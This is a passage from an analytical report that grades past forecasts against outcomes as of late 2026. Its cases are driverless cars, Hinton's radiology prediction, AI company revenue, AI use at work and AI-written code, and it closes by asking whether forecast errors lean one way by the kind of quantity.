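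| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Private car ownership will all but end in major US cities | 2025 | Not met |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | Tesla will have more than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2025 | Tesla will have 500 robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | Musk cut the target to about 60 in November |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2025 | Tesla's service will expand to six more cities | End of 2025 | None of the six |

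*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 predictions about driverless cars that major executives had made by 2017. By the end of 2025, 18 had come due and none of the 20 had come true. The executives all shared the same excitement, so the 18 misses are not independent.

Forecasts about driverless cars were wrong mainly about scale. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, began carrying the public without a driver in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. A forecast of one small driverless service by 2021 would have been right.

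### Three surveys of the industry

The consultancy McKinsey has surveyed people in the industry three times about when they expect driverless vehicles to arrive. Most of its questions are about Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without a person ready to take over, but only in certain places and conditions. It surveyed 75 executives in 2021 for *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* and repeated the survey in summer 2023 for *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*. The third survey had 91 respondents, and Washinmura's *Autonomous Driving* (2026) dates it to January 2025.

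| Survey | Robotaxis at large scale | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2026 or later | 2026 or later |
| Summer 2023 | 2030 | 2028 to 2031 |
| January 2025 | 2030 | 2032 |

The robotaxi date appears not to have moved after 2023, but McKinsey's *Where to next?*, which covers the third survey, gives the 2023 forecast as 2029. Across all uses, McKinsey found that dates slipped by two to three years between the first two surveys and by another one to two years between the second and third. They therefore slipped by 1 to 1.5 years per calendar year at first, and by about 0.7 to 1.3 after that. In early 2025 the industry still estimated that robotaxis at scale were about five years away, as it had in 2021.

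The later dates show that respondents changed their minds, not necessarily that their earlier forecasts were wrong. A forecast of "2026 or later" can't be too early, and McKinsey doesn't define "large scale". In a firmer forecast from 2021, most respondents expected private cars that could drive themselves on highways to be possible by 2024 or 2025. No carmaker was selling a Level 4 car to private buyers by the end of 2025, and respondents to the third survey expected robotaxis to come first.

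Forecasters have since become more cautious. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) says large-scale use will come more slowly than people once expected. BCG's *Autonomous Vehicles* predicts large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035.

### Driverless service in late 2026

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), up from just over 400,000 in February. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) counts 15 American cities with a Waymo service, while *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) counts 13 operating areas. Bloomberg's estimates for each city, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars.

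Though large for a new service, these numbers are tiny for a country of 348 million people. If Americans average two car trips a day each, they make about 4.9 billion a week, and Waymo provides 0.01% of them. About one in 72,000 cars on American roads is a Waymo. Its share of trips is higher in California, where it is busiest. It provided about 357,000 rides a week there in September, or roughly one in 1,500 car trips on the same assumption.

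Waymo would need almost seven years to reach 1% of American car trips even if its rides doubled every year. From February to November 2026, its rides grew at an annual rate of only about 35%, and at that pace reaching 1% would take about 15 years. Both estimates exclude Waymo's competitors and are rough, because Waymo publishes its ride counts as rounded minimums.

Waymo calculates that its driverless cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities. Over 270 million miles up to June 2026, the cars had about 185 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

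The comparison has limits. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so old miles may be poor evidence about today's cars. Deaths are also too rare to compare. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven, so human drivers would have caused only three or four deaths over this distance.

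Freeways have been harder for driverless cars. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them, as it had for more than two months after similar incidents in May. It kept offering rides on city streets.

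### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, published dated forecasts on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every January since. Many people thought him very pessimistic at the time. He argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that forecasters confuse the speed of research with the speed at which products spread. He saw a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and he rode in Google's self-driving car on a California freeway in 2012.

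Most of his dates are the earliest he thought something could happen. The table covers his main forecasts about cars in the United States.

| Event | No earlier than | State in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with fixed stops and limited hours | 2021 | Phoenix suburbs from October 2020, city centres later | About right |
| Driverless taxis in ten major cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 | Right |
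| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | 15 cities | Almost certainly right |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major city | 2032 | Nearly so in San Francisco since 2024 | Too slow by about eight years |
| A freeway lane for driverless cars only | 2021 | None | Right, but still not here five years later |
| A city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027, and by 2031 | No known plans | First date almost certainly right, second probably too fast |
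| Electric cars reach 30% of new car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Almost certainly right |

Brooks doesn't fully accept that his forecast of 2032 for taxis that stop anywhere was too late. He argues that Waymo's cars aren't truly driverless, because remote staff help them out of difficulty, and that they don't always stop where the passenger wants. The second point is fair, and Brooks has himself been dropped off down the street. But in mid-2026 he decided to count services with remote help when judging his forecast for 50 cities, and by that standard the 2032 date was much too late.

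Brooks's other successes are less impressive than they look. A "no earlier than" date is wrong only if the event comes sooner, so a forecaster can be right by naming almost any early year. Brooks admits that 2027 was probably a wildly optimistic date for electric cars to reach 30% of sales, even though the forecast will count as correct. Only his forecast of a parking ban also has a latest date, and he thinks it is in grave danger of failing. He expected cities to reorganise themselves around driverless cars too soon, although he underestimated how quickly the cars would become capable within a single city.

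### Hinton and the radiologists

At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He also said people should stop training radiologists immediately. Gans, who was in the audience, remembers that the other researchers on stage didn't object. He distinguishes Hinton's prediction about AI's performance from his advice about training radiologists.

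Hinton's prediction was about accuracy, and it has held up fairly well. According to Knowable Magazine, AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance. But Hinton didn't say which scans he meant or how to compare AI with radiologists. The ten-year deadline looks about right if he meant particular tasks, such as finding one disease on one type of image, but the question is still open if he meant everything radiologists do with images.

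The advice implied a forecast that there would soon be little work for new radiologists, since a doctor who began training in radiology in 2016 would have finished around 2021, when Hinton's first deadline fell. One writer in The New Republic was a university student when Hinton spoke and by 2024 was in the second year of specialist training in radiology.

The evidence on jobs points the other way:

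- The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff in Rochester, Minnesota, grew by 55% after 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.
- The job site Indeed had more radiology jobs in 2025 than five years earlier, as CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports.
- Quiroz-Gutierrez puts radiologists' average pay in 2025 at $571,000, which doesn't suggest a profession with too little work.

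The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that radiology jobs will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all jobs. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years. These forecasts could prove as wrong as Hinton's.

Radiologists have adopted AI gradually. In a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology, about 30% said they used it in their work. Hinton has since revised his view, though he still thinks he was right about the general direction. The Decoder quotes him as saying that AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" and more accurate instead of replacing them.

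Greater efficiency can still reduce the number of jobs. If AI lets each radiologist read 20% more scans and the number of scans stays the same, hospitals need 17% fewer radiologists. If the number of scans rises by 30%, they need 8% more. Radiologists who spoke to CNN said demand for imaging was growing, partly because the population is ageing. Hinton couldn't have inferred how many scans doctors would order from his forecast of AI's accuracy.

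### From a demonstration to a service

A driverless car can do well in a demonstration without being able to handle the rare situations that a regular service has to cope with. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that remote staff helped Waymo's cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a ten-mile demonstration has about a 95% chance of needing no help. But Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state that quarter, so staff helped them about 1,760 times a day.

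Rare situations can also affect many cars at once. When much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars could treat these as stop signs but sometimes asked a person to confirm, and the requests came faster than staff could answer them. Brooks describes waiting cars blocking junctions.

Regulators must approve a driverless-taxi service and can withdraw approval, as California did for freeways. General Motors' driverless-taxi company, Cruise, ran a regular service in San Francisco before Waymo did. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it permanently in December 2024.

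McKinsey's third group of respondents ranked uncertainty about liability and regulation as a medium-sized problem, because there are no settled rules for dividing liability among suppliers, carmakers and users. A hospital that lets software read scans alone faces the same uncertainty over who is liable for a missed tumour.

Respondents to the third survey saw high costs as the biggest problem, whereas 60% of respondents in each of the first two had named regulation as the main obstacle. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong, though the division's other businesses contributed to that loss.

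Finally, people have to change their routines. Waymo employs people to clean and charge its cars, and pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. It has also trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its vehicles. A radiology department has to connect the software to its systems and decide who checks the results.

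Suppose a company has to complete these five steps (rare-case reliability, approval, liability, equipment and routines) one after another, and each has a 70% chance of finishing on time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five finish on time is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.17

The company will probably complete any given step on time, yet it has an 83% chance of launching late. If each late step adds a year, the average delay is 1.5 years (5 × 0.3), and the chance of a delay of at least two years is 47%. A forecaster who adds up the most likely time for each step will therefore usually give a date that is too early.

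Steps often share causes of delay. For example, a serious crash can hold up both approval and liability rules. If all five steps always ran late together, the chance of launching on time would rise to 70%, but the average delay would still be 1.5 years, because the company would lose five years whenever it was late. Working on several steps at once reduces the average delay. If all five could run side by side, the launch would be only one year late even if several steps were each a year late.

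The example treats the steps as equally difficult, which they probably weren't for cars. Brooks says people now generally accept that driving itself was much harder to automate than anyone had believed, so reliability may account for most of the delay. Delayed steps can explain why AI hasn't replaced radiologists yet, but not why hospitals hired more of them, which depended on demand for scans.

Software that needs few of these steps can spread much faster. Brooks argues that even software usually takes 20 years or more to reach wide use, but chatbots took far less time. They need no new vehicles, and a user can often notice and correct a mistake before it does harm.

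### Forecasts as sales pitches

Company heads had good reasons to name early dates whether or not they believed them. Brooks notes that many Tesla buyers paid in advance for software because they expected it to let their cars work as taxis. In McKinsey's first survey, respondents from start-ups, which depend heavily on raising money, gave earlier dates than those from traditional companies. So Zimmer's forecast that driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years is weak evidence of what informed people expected.

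Commercial motives can't explain all the early dates. A respondent can't raise money with one of 75 survey answers, yet the industry's predicted dates slipped by about a year per year. Hinton wasn't selling radiology software when he said people should stop training radiologists. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had no obvious commercial reason to name early dates for everyday tasks such as phone banking, but they did. Even Brooks, who was arguing against the industry's promises, seems to have predicted too early a date for cities to make room for driverless cars.

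Without the company heads' forecasts, there is less evidence, and some of it is selective. People remember Hinton's forecast largely because the jobs part was wrong, and no comparable survey from 2016 shows what radiologists expected. The McKinsey surveys are better evidence because McKinsey asked similar questions three times, but the respondents also work in the driverless-vehicle industry and may believe their own companies' promises.

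## AI company revenue and use at work

AI companies' revenue grew faster than nearly all forecasters expected. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast of revenue for the end of 2025 was about half the actual figure. Forecasts of how much people would use AI at work were more accurate. But large effects on jobs and output haven't appeared, and driverless cars and AI radiology spread slowly even where the technology worked.

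### The miss on 2025 revenue

The survey's $16 billion forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was 0.93 doublings too low, and about half of that came from an outdated starting figure. The organisers told respondents that the companies' annualised revenue was $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 number for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion.

| | Respondents | Actual | Error in doublings |
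|---|---|---|---|
| Starting revenue | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | −0.45 |
| Growth to the end of 2025 | 3.4 times | 4.75 times | −0.48 |
| Revenue at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −0.93 |

With the right starting figure and the same growth, the forecast would have been about $22 billion.

The split between error from the starting figure and error about growth is less clear if some respondents noticed that the OpenAI number was from August. They would have allowed for 16 months of growth instead of 12. Growth of 3.4 times in 16 months is 2.5 times a year, which is within the range of two to three times a year that many respondents said they were extrapolating. Anyone who reasoned this way was not misled by the old starting figure, and their whole error was in the growth rate they assumed.

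Another possibility is that people misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025. When revenue grows 4.75-fold over a year at a steady rate, the year's total is about half of December's annualised revenue. Someone who forecast revenue perfectly but misread the question would therefore have answered about $15 billion, very close to the median answer.

Epoch AI doubts that this happened often. Of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, nine clearly used annualised revenue and two clearly used full-year revenue, while the other 22 didn't make clear which they used. The organisers had also supplied an annualised starting figure, so anyone who multiplied it by a growth rate got an annualised forecast even if they had misread the question. Cotra misread the question but later concluded that the mistake hadn't mattered, because she had made her forecast this way.

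### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to a securities filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The two figures total about $131 billion.

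Todd reports that superforecasters expected the two companies to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. They passed it by July, at least five months early, and the forecast is now 0.5 doublings too low. The *AI 2027* scenario put the largest AI company at $38 billion in September 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) reports that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July, so even that scenario was about 0.8 doublings too low.

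In January 2026, Cotra forecast combined revenue of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone have passed her $110 billion median. She described her forecast as roughly a fivefold rise, but her median was only 3.6 times her starting figure of $30.5 billion, and a fivefold rise would have been about $150 billion.

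Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion looks too high. If Anthropic keeps growing as it did from July to October and OpenAI stays where it is, their combined revenue will end the year at about $144 billion. xAI is too small to close the gap. Its revenue was less than $1 billion a year before SpaceX bought it, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

The companies also underestimated their own growth. Epoch AI compared the growth they had reportedly projected to investors for 2026 with the trends in their past revenue. The table applies both growth rates to their revenue at the end of 2025.

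| | End of 2025 | Growth the company expected | Growth on past trend | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $21 billion | 2.2 times, to $46 billion | 3.4 times, to $71 billion | $50 billion |
| Anthropic | $9 billion | at most 4 times, to $36 billion | 10 times, to $90 billion | $81 billion |

Anthropic's highest revenue expectation was already 1.2 doublings too low in October, though the comparison is rough because the companies may have meant full-year revenue. The companies had better data than any outsider and good reasons to impress investors, but their figures add up to $82 billion, less than the superforecasters expected. The heads of car companies, who had similar reasons to impress investors, made forecasts that were far too high.

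OpenAI may since have made the opposite error and forecast too high. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's latest quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections and that its annualised revenue had not grown for two months. If the early budget was about right and the later projections were too high, OpenAI probably raised its expectations too far during the year.

### Why forecasters expected a slowdown

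It was sensible for forecasters to expect slower growth, because technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely more than double it in a year (You and Bye). OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had grown 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, so a forecaster who looked at other companies would have expected growth to slow sharply in 2026. A forecaster who assumed the 2025 growth rate would continue would have predicted $141 billion for the end of 2026, which will probably be closer to the actual figure than the forecasts from the superforecasters, Cotra or Todd.

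You and Bye suggest that coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs with little supervision, became good enough around the end of 2025 to attract much more spending. OpenAI's revenue had grown in a similar burst after it released ChatGPT, from about $28 million in 2022 to an annualised $1 billion in 2023, before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Forecasters who expect each burst to fade can still underestimate total revenue, because another may follow.

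Growth now seems to be slowing. The two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and took about four months to double again. It then grew by only about 25% over roughly the next three months. Anthropic warns in its filing that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). The superforecasters may have correctly predicted that growth would slow but misjudged when.

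About 70% of the two companies' growth in 2026 came from Anthropic. The forecasts that were too low for this year therefore mostly underestimated the same thing, Anthropic's success in selling AI for programming.

### Two ways to count a sale

OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. Many customers buy access to AI models through a cloud provider, which keeps part of the price. If a customer pays $100 and the provider passes on $70, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and OpenAI would record $70. You and Bye point out that this inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. A forecast of the two companies' combined revenue therefore depends partly on how many customers buy through cloud providers and which company's models they buy.

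Reports about a single company can also conflict. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, but EconoTimes' account implies about $50 billion at almost the same time.

OpenAI's quarterly revenue supports the lower figure. The company had $10 billion in revenue from July to September, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. If its annualised revenue had been $70 billion in September, it would have brought in $5.8 billion that month and an average of $2.1 billion in each of July and August. That average is $25 billion annualised, but You and Bye put OpenAI above $40 billion in August. Annual recurring revenue can include contracts that customers have signed but not yet started paying for, which might explain the difference.

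The figures for Anthropic agree. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) puts its revenue for the same quarter at $16.8 billion. This is equivalent to $67 billion a year, which is between the $65 billion for July and the $81 billion for October.

Using $70 billion for OpenAI would raise the combined total to $151 billion. The superforecasters' and Cotra's forecasts would still be too low, and Todd's would still be too high.

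### Hours of work with AI

In 2025, LEAP's experts forecast that Americans would use generative AI in 4% of their work hours that year, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030 (medians, as quoted in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*). Todd puts the 2025 outcome at 5.7%, which makes the 2025 forecast 0.5 doublings too low.

However, the experts forecast that the share would double, and it grew by only about 40%. The organisers had told them that the share was 2.0% in September 2024, based on an early version of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that a later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the experts had started from 4.1% and still expected the share to double, they would have forecast 8.2%, which is 0.5 doublings too high.

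The measurements come from a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The survey asks how many days a week people use AI and for how long on those days, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*. People may misremember this, and the wide range for 2024 leaves room for a large error. The date of the 5.7% figure is also uncertain. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) came out in mid-November, so the figure may describe late summer rather than the end of the year.

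The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share had risen to 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will be about 8% at the end of 2027 and 12% at the end of 2030. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will be about 9% and 20%. The experts' forecast for 2027 looks reasonable, but their forecast for 2030 depends on the share continuing to grow by the same percentage each year. Todd's forecast of 12% for 2027 would need growth to speed up.

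Most of the increase in AI use at work came from new users. Between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of employed adults who had used AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. If users work about as many hours as other people, they used AI for roughly 15% of their work hours at the start of that period and 16% at the end.

### Firms' plans

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to in six months. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) reported that 5.4% used it in February 2024 and about 6.6% expected to by early autumn. About 6% were using it that autumn, so firms slightly overestimated their own adoption. A gap that small could come from sampling or from different firms answering each time.

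A change in the survey's wording complicates comparisons over longer periods. The bureau used to ask about AI used "in producing goods or services", which firms could read as excluding tasks such as drafting emails or checking accounts. In late 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function, and the share of firms reporting AI use rose from roughly 10% to more than 15%. Comparing firms' earlier plans with answers to the new question would therefore make it look as though they had greatly underestimated their own use.

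These shares are much lower than the share of workers who use AI (39%) because the bureau counts firms, most of which are small, and because employees often use AI without a company policy.

### Who writes the code

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. Anthropic later reported in a securities filing that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). If Anthropic first passed 90% that month, Amodei's forecast was a year too early even for his own company, but the filing covers only one month, so Anthropic may have passed 90% sooner.

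Todd suggests that what AI company leaders predict will happen in six months usually takes six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast fits that rule if he meant code at Anthropic, but it was much further off if he meant all code. A month after he spoke, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in some of his company's projects. For the whole industry to reach 90% by September, almost every programmer would have had to change how they worked within five months.

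The percentage of code written by AI can also mislead. If programmers write as much code as before and AI adds nine times that amount, AI writes 90% of the total without replacing any of their work. Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic, where each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers still typed as much as in 2024, AI would have written about 98% of the code. In practice, they now spend more of their time directing and reviewing.

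### Jobs and output

Few numerical forecasts about jobs and output have reached their target dates. Todd says he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and he thinks they were right. The ILO's *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), which reviews evidence from seven countries, finds that AI has caused little large-scale job displacement and that productivity gains are real but uneven. But the LEAP report cites research suggesting that employers have begun to cut entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI.

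The survey of work hours helps explain why output has changed so little. Workers said that AI saved them 2.2% of their hours in the second quarter of 2026, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, up from 1.6% in late 2024. If they had spent all the extra saved time on more work, output per hour would have risen by about 0.6% in nearly two years. Economists would struggle to distinguish that from normal fluctuations in productivity. Some workers may have used the saved time for breaks instead.

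Economists disagree about whether larger effects are on the way. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) describes two explanations for the lack of a visible effect. AI may be useful for only a modest share of valuable work, in which case the gains will stay small, or firms may still be adjusting, in which case the gains will come later. Federal Reserve economists lean towards the second explanation. Fortune (2025) reports that they think AI will most likely make a noteworthy contribution to productivity, depending on how quickly and thoroughly firms adopt it. They set no date, so their forecast will be hard to score.

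AI companies can earn large revenues while AI has little effect on total output. An estimate by You and Bye puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue at about $100 billion in August 2026, roughly a thousandth of the world economy. That revenue could double again without visibly changing GDP, apart from the accompanying spending on chips and data centres.

### Public concern

The AI Digest respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share was about 0.4% when they made their forecasts. They expected it to grow roughly fivefold during 2025, to 2%, but it grew by only about half.

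The respondents with the highest forecasts, above 5%, expected AI to disrupt the job market or raise alarm about safety. For those who expected job losses, the error about public concern came from the error about jobs. Epoch AI suspects that many of the others picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

The question is also a poor measure of concern, because someone can worry a great deal about AI and still name inflation or immigration as the most important problem. Cotra would have preferred to track where AI ranks among all the issues people care about, but didn't know of a regular poll that measured this. So few people name technology that chance can also affect the results. In a poll of 1,000 people, the whole rise during 2025 amounts to about two respondents.

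### Why spending can outrun its effects

OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue has grown about 20-fold since the start of 2025, while the share of American work hours in which people use AI has grown about 1.5-fold since late 2024. If use grew at a similar rate in other countries, customers now pay about 13 times as much for each hour of work with AI. Much of the increase is probably spending on agents. A programmer might spend ten minutes giving instructions to several agents that then run for hours. The customer pays for all the computation, but the programmer may report only ten minutes of AI use.

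A few heavy users can therefore provide most of a company's revenue. Suppose a firm has 100 employees. Ninety have a $20 monthly subscription, and five programmers each spend $2,000 a month on agents. The programmers are 5% of the staff but account for 85% of the firm's AI spending. A forecaster who estimated revenue from the number of people using AI would miss most of it. Even the survey of work hours doesn't measure how intensively people use AI in each hour. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* describes a more detailed approach, in which nearly 14,000 workers said which of their occupation's main tasks they regularly use AI for.

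Firms can also buy AI much faster than they can reorganise work around it. A manager can approve a subscription in a day, but getting more finished work out of it may mean changing who checks what, connecting old computer systems and retraining staff. LEAP's panellists named such integration problems among the main barriers to adoption, and noted that the employees who have to redesign the work may fear that AI will replace them.

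Two studies from 2026 test this explanation on programmers, who have probably taken up AI faster than other workers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share the firm later reversed did not rise. A determined firm can therefore fairly quickly change how its programmers work. But a count of proposed changes doesn't show whether customers got better software.

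Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. Customers pay AI companies for the computation behind coding activity whether or not it leads to a release, so revenue can grow in line with coding activity while the benefit to users grows only in line with releases.

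Slow reorganisation could explain the gap, since people still have to review, test and approve what AI writes. It could also be that much of the extra code isn't worth releasing, or that people don't want much more software. If slow reorganisation is the cause, releases should catch up as firms find faster ways to review and test code. If the extra code has little value, they won't, and some customers may eventually cut their spending on agents.

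## Does the kind of quantity explain the direction of error?

Across all the cases so far, about as many forecasts were too high as too low. In the AI Digest survey, the same people underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem. These results don't fit the common view that experts simply underestimate AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, cites the 2021 benchmark contest as evidence that leading researchers consistently underestimate progress in their own field.

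### The cases side by side

The last column gives an estimate of how many separate events each row is based on. For example, the 18 driverless-car forecasts count as one event because the same wave of excitement produced them all.

| Quantity | Forecaster | Years ahead | Direction | Size | Separate events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Chip industry, 2001 | 15 | Too high | 2.5 doublings | 1 |
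| Transistors per chip | Chip industry, 2001 | 15 | Slightly high | 0.3 doublings | 1 |
| US data-centre electricity | EPA, 2007 | 4 | Too high | 0.65 doublings | 1 |
| Cost of largest training run | Cotra, 2020 | 5 | Too high | 1 doubling | 1 |
| Cost of largest training run | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2 | Too low | About 3.5 doublings | 1 |
| Algorithmic progress | Cotra, 2020 | 5 | Too low | 30% a year against 200% | 1 |
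| MATH score | Contest forecasters, 2021 | 1 | Too low | 1.94 in log-odds | 1 |
| Classifier robustness | Contest forecasters, 2021 | 1 | Slightly high | 0.18 in log-odds | 1 |
| Five benchmarks | AI Digest respondents, 2024 | 1 | Mixed | From 1.03 too low to 0.55 too high in log-odds | 1 or 2 |
| Eleven nearest milestones | AI researchers, 2016 | 3 to 7 | Too early | Six unmet in 2023 | Several |
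| Mathematical milestones | Several groups, 2016 to 2025 | 8 to 50 | Too late | 5 to 40 years | 1 or 2 |
| Human brain simulation | Markram, 2009 | 10 | Too early | At least 7 years | 1 |
| Matching the best virologists on a test | Biosecurity experts and superforecasters | Over 5 | Too late | At least 5 years | 1 |
| Novices' laboratory success with AI | 77 forecasters, 2025 | Under 1 | Too high | 1.9 in log-odds | 1 |
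| Driverless cars | Executives, by 2017 | Up to 9 | Too early | 18 of 18 missed | 1 |
| AI company revenue | AI Digest respondents, 2024 | 1 | Too low | 0.93 doublings | 1 |
| Work hours with AI | LEAP experts, 2025 | Under 1 | Too low | 0.5 doublings | 1 |
| Public concern | AI Digest respondents, 2024 | 1 | Too high | 1.18 in log-odds | 1 |

Eight rows are clear over-forecasts and seven are clear under-forecasts. All seven under-forecasts are about language models, the companies that train them or the people who use them. The over-forecasts have much less in common. Their causes included transistors that leaked at low voltages, companies sharing servers more efficiently, a lack of knowledge about which details of a neuron matter, and the rare situations that driverless cars had to cope with.

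The over-forecasts are therefore broader evidence, but they are also a more selective sample. People remember Markram's promise and the car executives' deadlines partly because they weren't met.

### One surprise behind many errors

A single surprise, such as the arrival of reasoning models, can produce many forecasting errors. Scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, and many people expected meaningful progress to take years, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning models, scored over 75%.

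The same kind of training, reinforcement learning, also raised scores in mathematics, programming and virology, and better programming then brought in revenue. A forecaster who didn't anticipate the effects of this training would have forecast both the scores and the revenue too low.

A standard formula gives the number of independent errors that a set of related errors is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

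Here n is the number of errors and ρ is the average correlation between them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If the seven under-forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, they count as 1.75 independent errors. Adding more benchmarks would barely raise this effective number, because it can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. If the eight over-forecasts have a correlation of 0.1, they count as 4.7 independent errors.

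Both correlations are guesses, because too few questions have been settled to measure them. But the under-forecasts would be strong evidence of a general bias only if their correlation were much lower than 0.5.

### Scorecards from the same forecasters

The table can't fully separate the effect of the quantity from the effect of the forecaster, because different people usually forecast different quantities. A better test is to compare one forecaster's errors on several quantities.

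*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step how AI might progress until the end of 2027, with numbers for many quantities. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded, compared the actual pace of events with the scenario's, where a pace of 1 means on schedule. The later results come from two updates and from the team's comments on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI.

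| | February 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's revenue | Slightly ahead, $20 billion against $18 billion | Further ahead |
| Computing power | Mostly on pace | – |
| Length of coding tasks | 1.04 or 0.66 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | Behind, 74.5% against 85% | Dropped |
| Leading company's valuation | 0.44 | About on pace |
| Speed-up of AI research | 0.17 | Five months ahead |
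| Public concern | – | Largest error |

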